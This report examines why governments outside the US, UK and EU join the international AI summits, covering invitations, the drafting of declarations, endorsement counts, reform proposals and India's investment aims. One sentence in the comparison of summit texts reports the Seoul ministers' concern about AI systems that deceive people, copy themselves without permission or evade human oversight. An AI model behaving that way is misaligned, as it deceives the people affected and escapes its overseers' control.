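# Why governments outside the US, UK and EU engage with international AI safety summits

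## The summits and the governments that attend them

Since November 2023, governments have held four summits on the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a sixth in 2028. The summit series has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each host draws up its own guest list and agenda. Companies, researchers and campaigners also attend, but only governments and a few international organisations sign the declarations. Most of the signatory countries have no leading AI developer. The United States has the leading companies and the United Kingdom founded the series, so their reasons for taking part are fairly clear, but those of countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Singapore need more explanation.

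### Frontier AI and where its developers are

The early summits dealt mainly with frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Most frontier systems are language models, which learn from text to predict and produce language. Because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does, and a country can fall further behind even while its own models improve.

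Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, mainly because of the cost, and nearly all of them are in the US (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example) or China (DeepSeek and Alibaba). A frontier model needs enormous amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), as well as electricity and scarce researchers. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, told the New Delhi summit that the largest US technology companies invest about as much every year as the whole Apollo programme cost, adjusted for inflation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Chinese developers have less access to the best chips, but they can draw on a huge home market, many engineers and state support. Nearly everyone else rents access to these companies' models or adapts the ones that some of them release for download.

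### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

| Official name | Place and dates | Host | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | 58 endorsing countries on the day, 61 in later counts |
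| India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | About 118 countries |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come |
| Name not yet public | UAE, 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come |

The figures in the last column do not all count the same thing. The Bletchley Park figure comes from the declaration's list of countries represented. Twenty of the 28 are outside the US, the UK and the EU, including three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two in Latin America (Brazil and Chile). The Seoul figure comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which counted Australia, 27 other countries and the EU. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists only 27 countries, so at least one government attended but was not listed. China and Brazil,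 both present at Bletchley Park, are not on the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are.

The figures for Paris count endorsers, not attendees. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 endorsing countries on the closing day, not including the US or the UK. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the African policy institute Research ICT Africa, gives a later total of 61.

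The figures for New Delhi are the largest and the least precise. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) put participation at about 118 countries. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from an Indian government agency, lists delegations from "more than 100 countries" and 20 international organisations, and about 600,000 in-person visitors, since the event was also a public exhibition. By 21 February, which NeGD counts as part of the summit, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration (the 81 in The Pioneer's headline conflicts with its own text). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) cites the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's breakdown of the 88 into 86 countries and two organisations. If the attendance figure is right, thirty or so governments attended but did not endorse the declaration straight away. IANS's *91 countries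 and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three additions within days. By March the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, put the total at 92 countries, though that number almost certainly still includes the two organisations.

The series grew from 28 countries to more than a hundred in a little over two years. Some of that growth probably reflects rising demand, but attendance also depended on invitations, and the British government wanted a small first meeting about extreme risks. Later summits invited more governments and covered more subjects. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to safety, Paris added jobs and the public interest, and New Delhi put economic development first. Shortly before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* for keeping the most advanced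 systems at the centre, because no other forum concentrated on them. They also recognised that a wider scope could attract more participants. Attendance figures alone cannot show how much of the growth came from the broader agenda and how much from more invitations.

The 2027 Geneva summit may be smaller in one respect, because the Swiss government has dropped the meeting of heads of state and government to save money, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. NDTV (2026) reported that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the yearly meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. That should help delegations that can afford only one trip. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host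 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) named the UAE as host for 2028.

### Degrees of engagement

Governments can take part in a summit in several ways, some far more demanding than others. The least demanding is to attend. Chen Jiaqiang, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, was on the programme of the ministers' session in New Delhi, but Digital Watch recorded that he did not speak. One participant, in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, described Chinese participation as almost non-existent.

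The rank of a government's delegate is some indication of how much it values a summit, because leaders have little time. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, claimed that more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers attended the New Delhi summit. The leaders of Brazil, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka came in person, while South Korea sent a deputy prime minister, Kenya a cabinet secretary, Zimbabwe a deputy minister and Botswana an assistant minister. Rank is an imperfect measure, though, because some leaders have reasons to visit New Delhi other than AI, including those of Sri Lanka and Mauritius, which are India's neighbours in the Indian Ocean. The 2027 summit in Geneva will have no leaders' meeting, so rank will be much less informative that year.

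A government endorses a summit declaration by agreeing to be listed under it. Endorsement creates no legal duty and does not require attendance. New Zealand, which is not on the list of countries represented at Bletchley Park, joined that summit's declaration almost a year later, in October 2024. Attending a summit also does not count as endorsing its declaration. Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora spoke in New Delhi on 19 February, but her country joined the declaration only after the summit had closed.

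Governments can also contribute experts. At Bletchley Park, the UK started a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A British account held by the UK Parliament describes the report as a way to build shared understanding of capabilities and risks. Participating governments nominate experts to the panel that advises its writers. This gives a country with a few good researchers and no frontier company an inexpensive way to get information early and have some say over what counts as evidence.

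Technical work requires more resources. An AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, needs staff, computers and the cooperation of developers. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on this work, which led to the institute network later in 2024. Research ICT Africa lists the ten countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. None is in Africa or Latin America. Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that South Korea also pledged to create its own institute.

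Hosting is the most expensive way to take part and brings the most control, since the host shapes the agenda and the guest list. There is no rule for choosing the host. The Swiss government chose Geneva in June 2025 and worked with India on the preparations. In January 2026 it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the Swiss president announced the result there. The Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, to which sponsors can contribute, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

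Governments do not take up these forms of engagement in a set order. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration after barely appearing at the summit, and a state can nominate a scientist without sending its ministers. Judging how much a government cares about the series therefore requires looking at several forms of engagement together.

### Five working groups of states

Many of these countries are usually grouped as the Global South, meaning the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The term is convenient but coarse. It groups India with Barbados and leaves out South Korea and Canada, which also depend on other countries' frontier models. Counts based on it can also go wrong. Research ICT Africa assigned 75% of the New Delhi endorsers to the Global South and 35% to the Global North, a total of 110%. Sorting governments by what they bring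 to AI and what they lack is more useful, as long as the groups aren't mistaken for blocs.

China is the only AI power outside the West. It has its own frontier developers to regulate and does not need a summit to get access to advanced models. Other governments attend partly to hear about risks that Chinese and American companies may create, so China is a subject of discussion as well as a participant.

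Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada are wealthy technology states with universities and strong positions in parts of the industry. All four joined the Seoul agreement on safety institutes. South Korea's minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the New Delhi meeting that his country has strengths across the whole life cycle of AI, from semiconductors to specialised services. These states fear dependence, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that countries need options other than a choice "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler" (a giant cloud company). His remark is one version of the case for sovereign AI, meaning models, data or compute under a government's own control.

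The UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose main assets are capital and energy, invest in compute on a scale few states can match. Both attended the Bletchley Park summit and signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. In New Delhi, Saudi Arabia presented its Arabic language model, ALLaM, as the second best of its kind in the world. It also has a training programme that it said had reached 1.2 million people in a year.

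India, Brazil and Indonesia are large emerging economies that offer AI companies hundreds of millions of users and carry diplomatic weight, but they have far less compute than their size would suggest. India helped to organise the Paris summit and then hosted its own in New Delhi. Brazil attended Bletchley Park, does not appear on the Seoul ministerial statement, and sent President Lula to New Delhi. Indonesia is on the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi lists but has drawn much less attention than the other two.

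Kenya, Rwanda and Barbados serve here as examples of smaller or poorer states. Barbados is not poor by world standards and Kenya is not small, but each has little to bargain with and few officials to send to the many AI meetings. Kenya and Rwanda have been on the lists since Bletchley Park. Neither Barbados nor any other Caribbean state is on the Bletchley or Seoul list. Kenya's cabinet secretary, William Kabogo, said in New Delhi that his government lacks affordable compute, trusted cloud capacity, representative data, skills and research.

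Some participants fit none of the five. Switzerland, the next host, is a wealthy research country in Europe but outside the EU. At New Delhi, Russia and Cuba complained about sanctions. Classification could also come to affect how much influence a country has over the summits. Velasco and colleagues proposed a core track for leading AI countries, with criteria such as national capability or jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems, and a second track for a broader set of guests. Only core members would choose the hosts. China would easily qualify for the core track and Singapore might, but Kenya and Barbados would almost certainly be in the second.

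### Stated and inferred motives

A stated motive is the reason an official gives in public. An inferred motive is one an observer attributes to a government because its conduct fits that motive better than the alternatives. Governments seldom publish the internal papers that would show why they attend, so most claims about their motives are inferences, some much better supported than others.

A government's stated reasons for attending can match its actual ones. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that the Swiss government said openly that it wanted both to contribute to the debate on AI governance and to position the country as a research and innovation hub. Often the match is harder to establish, because a minister at a summit is addressing the host, other delegations, investors and voters at home in one short speech. Ministries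 within one government may also want different things. If the foreign ministry cares about relations with the host and the technology ministry cares about a data centre, the speech gives a reason acceptable to both.

Many speakers in New Delhi praised India and called for AI that benefits all, so those statements don't help distinguish one government's motives from another's. Specific demands are more useful evidence. Bogantes Zamora pointed out that Latin America provides 35% of the world's lithium and 40% of its copper, and asked for a fair share of the value. Russia's minister called for non-discriminatory access and an end to unilateral restrictions. He presented this as a principle, but Russia is under heavy sanctions and would gain directly.

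Spending is better evidence because it is costly, provided the money is real. The Pioneer reported more than $250 billion from New Delhi, but that figure consists of investment commitments, and some of the projects might have gone ahead without any summit. Memberships also take resources when they require staff or data, as a safety institute does, but they can be interpreted in opposite ways. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, and in July a treaty created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China could want a rival to the summits, or a place in every forum.

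A government's motives are easiest to identify when different motives would lead to different behaviour. A government that mainly wants investment would probably bring business leaders and care little about wording. One that wants influence over the rules would probably send negotiators early and object to drafts. One that wants status would probably offer to host, or at least have its president appear on stage.

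Declarations are the hardest evidence to interpret. The ministers in Seoul recognised a need for testing methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity", which clearly serves the interests of Kenya or Indonesia. Its inclusion shows that no endorsing government objected enough to refuse the text, but only knowing who took part in the drafting would show who asked for it.

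## Who is invited, who drafts and what an endorsement commits a government to

A summit's host has the most control over its declaration. It chooses the guests, sets the agenda, circulates a draft, collects objections and publishes the list of endorsers. Other governments can affect the result at every stage, but those without a frontier developer have little to bargain with, and their best chances to influence it come weeks before the summit opens.

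### Invitations

The British government invited a small group to Bletchley Park and a smaller one to the second day's meeting. On the first day, ministers from all the countries represented agreed the declaration. On the second, leaders and companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the same ten countries and the EU that later agreed in Seoul to cooperate on AI safety institutes. It does not list India, Brazil, Kenya or China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before.

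The smaller group met again online on 21 May 2024 for the leaders' session of the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the group's members promised to include a wide range of others in later conversations. Ministers from the larger group met the next day.

This arrangement left every African and Latin American government out of the talks on testing, although countries that import AI systems have an obvious interest in how well those systems are tested. South Korea and Singapore took part even though neither had a company at the Bletchley session, so having a frontier developer can't have been a requirement. Technical expertise and close ties with the US and the UK more likely explain their inclusion.

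Getting into the main summit has since become much easier. The Paris text, published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries, though these include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The host still chooses the guests, and Velasco and colleagues warned that an opaque choice can look like favouritism. A government the host overlooks can only ask for an invitation or wait for a different host.

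### The agenda

The UK published five objectives for the Bletchley Park summit on 4 September 2023, about two months before it took place. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI and the fifth concerned the good that safe AI could do around the world. Participants also raised other subjects. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI but will still feel the effects of its use. Some put access to data and compute among the most important needs. The summary doesn't name the governments that made these points. Because it is the chair's own account, the British government could include a concern without asking anyone else to accept it.

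Alongside the discussion of development, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. That sum is tiny by the standards of frontier AI, but it was probably more useful to the recipients than another sentence in the declaration.

Later hosts changed the agenda much more than any guest had. France chose five topics for Paris: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India chose seven for New Delhi and called them chakras. They covered skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth.

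Hosting or co-hosting is therefore the surest way for a government without a frontier developer to change what a summit discusses. A host can also ask companies for commitments separate from the declaration. In New Delhi, one set of voluntary commitments included work on datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. India has many such languages, and its government was much more likely to get that commitment as host than as one of a hundred guests.

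### Drafts and objections

EU documents give the clearest view of how a draft circulates, because the European Commission has to clear even a non-binding text with the member states. For Paris, the process took almost twelve weeks. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the sequence:

- On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it intended to take part and endorse the resulting statements.
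- On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate.
- On 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 the Commission presented drafts to a working party, whose members could also comment in writing.
- On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised in response to those comments.

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

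The schedule for New Delhi was tighter. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates the first EU paper to 15 January, five weeks before the summit. By 10 February the member states had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which still listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". India published almost the same text, with some spelling and grammar corrected and a blank space for the number of countries removed. A minister arriving in New Delhi on 16 February would have been at least six days too late to improve the declaration.

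These papers show that EU members could get changes made. They don't record what Kenya or Indonesia asked for, or when the Indian government sent either of them a draft. If other governments had a similar timetable, a ministry with two or three people working on AI would have struggled to read several versions, consult other departments and answer within a few weeks. The EU has a standing working party for this.

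A summit host can easily grant some requests, such as a mention in the final statement. The Paris statement acknowledged the African Union's continental AI strategy and looked forward to a summit in Kigali and a forum on AI ethics that Thailand was to host with UNESCO. These references gave Rwanda and Thailand some recognition and required nothing of the other endorsers. The host would have found it much harder to accept a demand for money, computer chips or binding rules.

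A government that does not get its way can refuse to endorse the declaration. This threat is stronger from some governments than from others. A declaration on frontier AI without the US would lack the country with most of the leading companies, while few people outside the Caribbean would notice if Barbados did not endorse it. Small states could have more influence by objecting as a group, but they would have to agree on a position in the same few weeks.

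### The four texts compared

The table below uses the ministers' statement from Seoul because it covers more countries than the leaders' declaration. For Paris, the table uses the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which member states received three days before the summit. For New Delhi, it uses the final text on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

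| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Possible "catastrophic" harm, with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | No description of severe risks; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | No mention; general support for secure and robust AI |
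| Access to AI | Bridging the digital divide | Easier access to AI resources for small firms, researchers and individuals | First on the list of priorities; open models; avoiding market concentration | A separate section on affordable access, with a voluntary charter |
| National sovereignty | Policies may differ with national circumstances and laws | Each government sets frameworks for its own jurisdiction | Countries own their transition strategies | Explicit respect for national sovereignty |
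| Development | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Joint research and training with developing countries | An urgent need to narrow inequalities and build capacity | The main subject of the text |
| Concrete duties (none legally binding) | Cooperate on research and meet again in 2024 | Work towards proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | Take part in a UN dialogue; optional projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs | None beyond continued cooperation; voluntary platforms and guides |

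The Seoul statement is the most specific about danger. Ministers described systems that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe, and wanted proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

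The passages on development became more prominent over the same period. At Bletchley Park, governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries, but only in one sentence of a text mainly about frontier risks. The first substantive section of the New Delhi declaration covered affordable access. That is a gain for governments that want cheaper AI, though the declaration provides no money and requires no one to supply chips or models. Governments that wanted protection from dangerous systems got less from New Delhi than they had from Seoul.

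All four texts leave governments free to choose their own rules, but only the New Delhi text uses the word "sovereignty". China, India and the US could all accept it for different reasons, since it protects both states that want to control their own data and states that reject international regulation of their companies.

### Endorsements and refusals

Every government represented at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration, including the US and China. The list of endorsing governments in Seoul was slightly different, with Brazil, China and Ireland missing. Velasco and colleagues state that the same 28 participants came to both summits, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul list unless some governments took part without endorsing the statement and others joined later. A government's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that it refused to endorse.

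The Brussels Times reported that China, India, France, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement, but the US and the UK didn't. A British government spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough and had too little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Totals also varied for this summit. HCAMag counted 64 signatories, including the Vatican, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 63, with 61 countries and the two regional bodies.

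A year later, both the US and the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Changes in the text may partly explain the US endorsement. The Paris statement referred to human rights, gender equality, the danger of market concentration and a UN dialogue on AI governance. None of these appear in the New Delhi declaration, which refers to "industry-led voluntary measures". The changes may have been meant to bring the US back, but they also fit the Indian government's own preference for growth.

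The British decision is harder to explain by the wording. If Britain refused in Paris because the text contained too little on global governance, it had a stronger reason to refuse in New Delhi, where the text contained even less. British policy may have changed, or the government may have been reluctant in Paris to endorse a text that the US had rejected. Either way, the spokesperson's explanation was probably incomplete.

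### Why the New Delhi totals differ

The Indian government first counted 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, from 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, as Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Only 89 of the 91 are countries, so headlines about 91 nations are slightly wrong.

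The most recent official list of names, on the AI Impact Summit page, is slightly short of that total, with 87 countries and the same two organisations making 89 entries. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it must date from after Bangladesh endorsed and before the other two did. The South Centre's later total of 92 would require one more endorser, which the official list does not name.

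All 27 EU member states are on the list, along with the US and the UK. The other 58 countries are these:

| Region | Countries on the official list |
|---|---|
| Africa (12) | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (10) | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |
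| Asia (18) | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Middle East outside Africa (5) | Iran, Israel, Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Oceania (3) | Australia, Fiji, New Zealand |
| Europe outside the EU and the UK, and the Caucasus (9) | Albania, Armenia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine |
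| North America (1) | Canada |

Costa Rica and Guatemala bring the number of endorsing countries outside the US, the UK and the EU to 60. Barbados is not among them, and Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries from the Bletchley Park list that are missing.

### Whether endorsement is cheap

Endorsing a declaration commits a government to very little. It doesn't have to change a law, spend money or report on what it has done. Daily Sabah (2026), in a report from Agence France-Presse, noted that the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments. When endorsement requires so little, a long list of signatories is weak evidence of how far the governments agree.

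The New Delhi list, which includes Russia and Ukraine as well as Iran and Israel, is consistent with this. The declaration's strongest verbs are "recognize" and "take note of", and it's hard to think of a policy that any of these four governments would have had to give up to endorse it. Their presence alone doesn't show that the commitments are weak, because states in conflict sometimes accept the same demanding treaty.

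The number of endorsers at each of the four summits doesn't show whether weaker texts attract more support, because the summits differed in size. New Delhi produced the vaguest declaration and the longest list of endorsers, but about 118 countries attended, whereas the UK invited fewer than 30 governments to Bletchley Park. About three quarters of the countries in New Delhi (89) endorsed the declaration, a smaller share than at Bletchley Park. Some of the others may have objected to something, and some may have needed more time to get approval, as the three late endorsements suggest.

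The US and British refusals in Paris are the main evidence against the view that endorsement means nothing. If the words had no consequences, both governments could have endorsed the statement and avoided the bad publicity. They evidently thought that even a non-binding text might create expectations or be quoted against them later. The EU's weeks of internal discussion suggest a similar concern, though EU institutions follow procedures for many texts that turn out to matter little. We can therefore learn more about a government's views from a refusal than from an endorsement.

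Summit texts can also affect what governments do afterwards. A ministry that wants a budget for AI testing can point to a declaration its government has endorsed, and diplomats can use agreed wording as the starting point for the next negotiation. The best example is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration. The institute network followed within months, and Kenya joined although it had not been in the leaders' group. Velasco and colleagues add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the earlier summits.

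It's hard to know how much of this the texts caused. Governments that already planned to open institutes had good reason to write institutes into the declaration, and might have cooperated without it. Velasco and colleagues also have some stake in the series' reputation, since one of them, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit.

The thresholds promised in Seoul were the most specific plan in any of the four broad texts, but they were not in the next one. The institutes did much better because a small group of governments wanted them and was ready to pay staff. By contrast, 27 countries and the EU had promised the thresholds jointly, and no one was in charge of them. A summit text can shape later rules and budgets when particular governments take responsibility for the follow-up, but otherwise it has little effect. Most governments without a frontier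 developer can't afford to take charge of much follow-up.

### Proposals for a more permanent design

Velasco and colleagues wanted to replace these improvised arrangements with agreed procedures. They divided the design of the series into five elements and compared several options for each.

| Element | Options | Authors' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding and a vote; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Bidding combined with regional rotation |
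| Secretariat | Light coordination by the host; a small core team that stays from one summit to the next; an independent permanent office | The small core team |
| Participants | The host decides; membership by set criteria; a core group plus the host's guests; open to every country | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider set of guests |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; planning by three successive hosts; an international steering committee | Planning by three successive hosts, with a committee of core members |
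| Frequency | Yearly, with continuing work in between; roughly every six months; yearly, with interim meetings | Yearly, with interim meetings |

A fixed rotation of hosts is predictable but may select a country that isn't ready to host, while bidding tends to favour rich countries. A permanent office would keep records and reduce the work for governments with few officials, but its location could cause distrust. China, for instance, doesn't belong to the OECD, where such an office might be based. Frequent meetings help governments keep up with the technology but make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

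The two-track proposal would most affect governments without a frontier developer. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders. Track 2 would include more countries and cover public-interest uses and AI's wider effects on society, with the host setting the agenda. Leading AI companies would join Track 1, possibly as observers. The proposal would also concentrate political declarations on Track 1, so most of the bargaining over texts would happen there.

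The possible criteria for Track 1 included national capability, authority over leading companies, expert talent, and existing or developing regulation. The paper lists 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the UK and the US. Membership would give India, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE a place that no longer depended on the host. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya attended the Bletchley Park summit but are not on the list.

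The paper argued that a small core of governments could reach agreement more quickly, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that handle broader AI questions. It also called for the series to address the needs of the Global South and to review the criteria periodically. Whether or not it is fair, the proposal would change who has influence, because a Track 2 government could speak and suggest projects but could not vote on the main agenda or the next host.

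The authors didn't discuss which countries their hosting rules would exclude. Only Track 1 members could bid, and hosting would rotate between regions. No African or Latin American country is on the proposed list, so neither region could host until one of its countries met the criteria. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit, even though the authors wanted hosts to be neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to visit.

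## Investment, computing power and national standing

Hosting a summit gives a government business contacts as well as control over the wording of a declaration. The heads of the largest AI companies come to its capital, often with announcements, and its ministers can hold a week of meetings with chip makers, cloud companies and investors that might otherwise take months to arrange. Visiting governments get a smaller share of the same benefits. Bernard Maissen, who heads the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, said in New Delhi that India was "a huge market" and that the summit opened new doors for collaboration, according to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*.

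India is the best case for studying these motives, because its officials explained their aims beforehand and companies put figures on their promises.

### Why the Indian government wanted the summit

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, explained the government's thinking ten weeks before India's AI Impact Summit, at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). He said AI was the one opportunity many countries of the Global South have to "leapfrog" on the path of development, and he hoped it would help India become at least a middle-income country.

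Krishnan said openly that the government had tried to shift the emphasis from safety to what AI can do for human development. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had repeatedly told officials not to look at AI with fear. Krishnan explained India's optimism by saying that earlier industrial revolutions replaced manual labour, whereas AI threatens office work, which makes up a much smaller share of jobs in India than in rich countries. His interviewer cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans but only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Playing down safety was therefore unlikely to lose Modi much support at home. But having few office workers does not protect a country from other risks, such as an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

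The more material reason was a shortage of compute. The government's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.25 billion. The ministry considered paying part of the cost of new data centres but decided this would limit how many it could support, so it chose to subsidise users instead. Private operators build the capacity and offer it at an agreed price, and the government covers part of that price for start-ups, researchers and students. This makes a small budget go further but depends on companies building the data centres, so the ministry had a strong reason to bring as many companies as possible to New Delhi.

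The summit's seven themes closely match these priorities. The theme on AI resources reflects the shortage of compute, and the theme on efficient systems fits Krishnan's case for deploying AI frugally. Only one of the seven, secure and trusted AI, is mainly about safety. The South Centre sees the list as evidence that India put the needs of developing countries at the centre of the discussion. That is compatible with India pursuing its own interests, since India and other developing countries such as Kenya all want cheaper compute.

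Their interests differ more over selling technology. Krishnan said a key message of the summit would be what Indian institutions and companies can offer, and he mentioned India's digital public infrastructure (state-backed systems for tasks such as identification and payment). For an African government, India is a possible supplier as well as a spokesman, and perhaps a cheaper supplier than the US or China.

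Status is harder to separate from these commercial aims, because a reputation as a serious AI country also helps to attract investors. Many governments would like to be seen with prominent guests, and India's summit drew several. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* names the leaders of France and Spain, the UN secretary-general António Guterres, and the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This guest list supported the claim by India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who told the Associated Press that other countries now saw India as "a trusted AI partner to the Global South" (Fortune, 2026).

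### What companies pledged

The Indian government's figure for AI investment rose during the summit and was lower afterwards. Vaishnaw first expected more than $200 billion to flow into Indian AI over the next two years, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026) reported that on 20 February he claimed more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital and advanced technology. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* quoted his $250 billion figure but itself put the total at more than $200 billion. By 2 March, The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026) gave expected investment as "over USD 200 billion".

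These numbers probably measure different things. The lower one began as a two-year forecast, while the higher one adds up pledges that run much longer. The table groups the largest pledges by when the companies made them. The earlier ones come from Fortune and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, and the later ones from Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

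| Company | Amount | Period | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | Five years | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Before the summit |
| Reliance Industries and Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | At the summit |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | At the summit |
| Blackstone and partners | $600 million in Neysa, an Indian cloud company | One investment | At the summit |

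Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, account for $210 billion, or 84% of the minister's $250 billion. Adding the three American pledges to that $210 billion would bring the total to $277.5 billion, so the minister's figure may include money promised months earlier. Microsoft also said in New Delhi that it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. That plan includes the $17.5 billion for India, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

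The two-year forecast looks high compared with these pledges. If the five largest investors spread their spending evenly, it would come to roughly $40 billion a year, or $80 billion in two years. Companies may spend more at the start, and smaller investors will add something, but it's hard to see how the total would reach $200 billion by early 2028.

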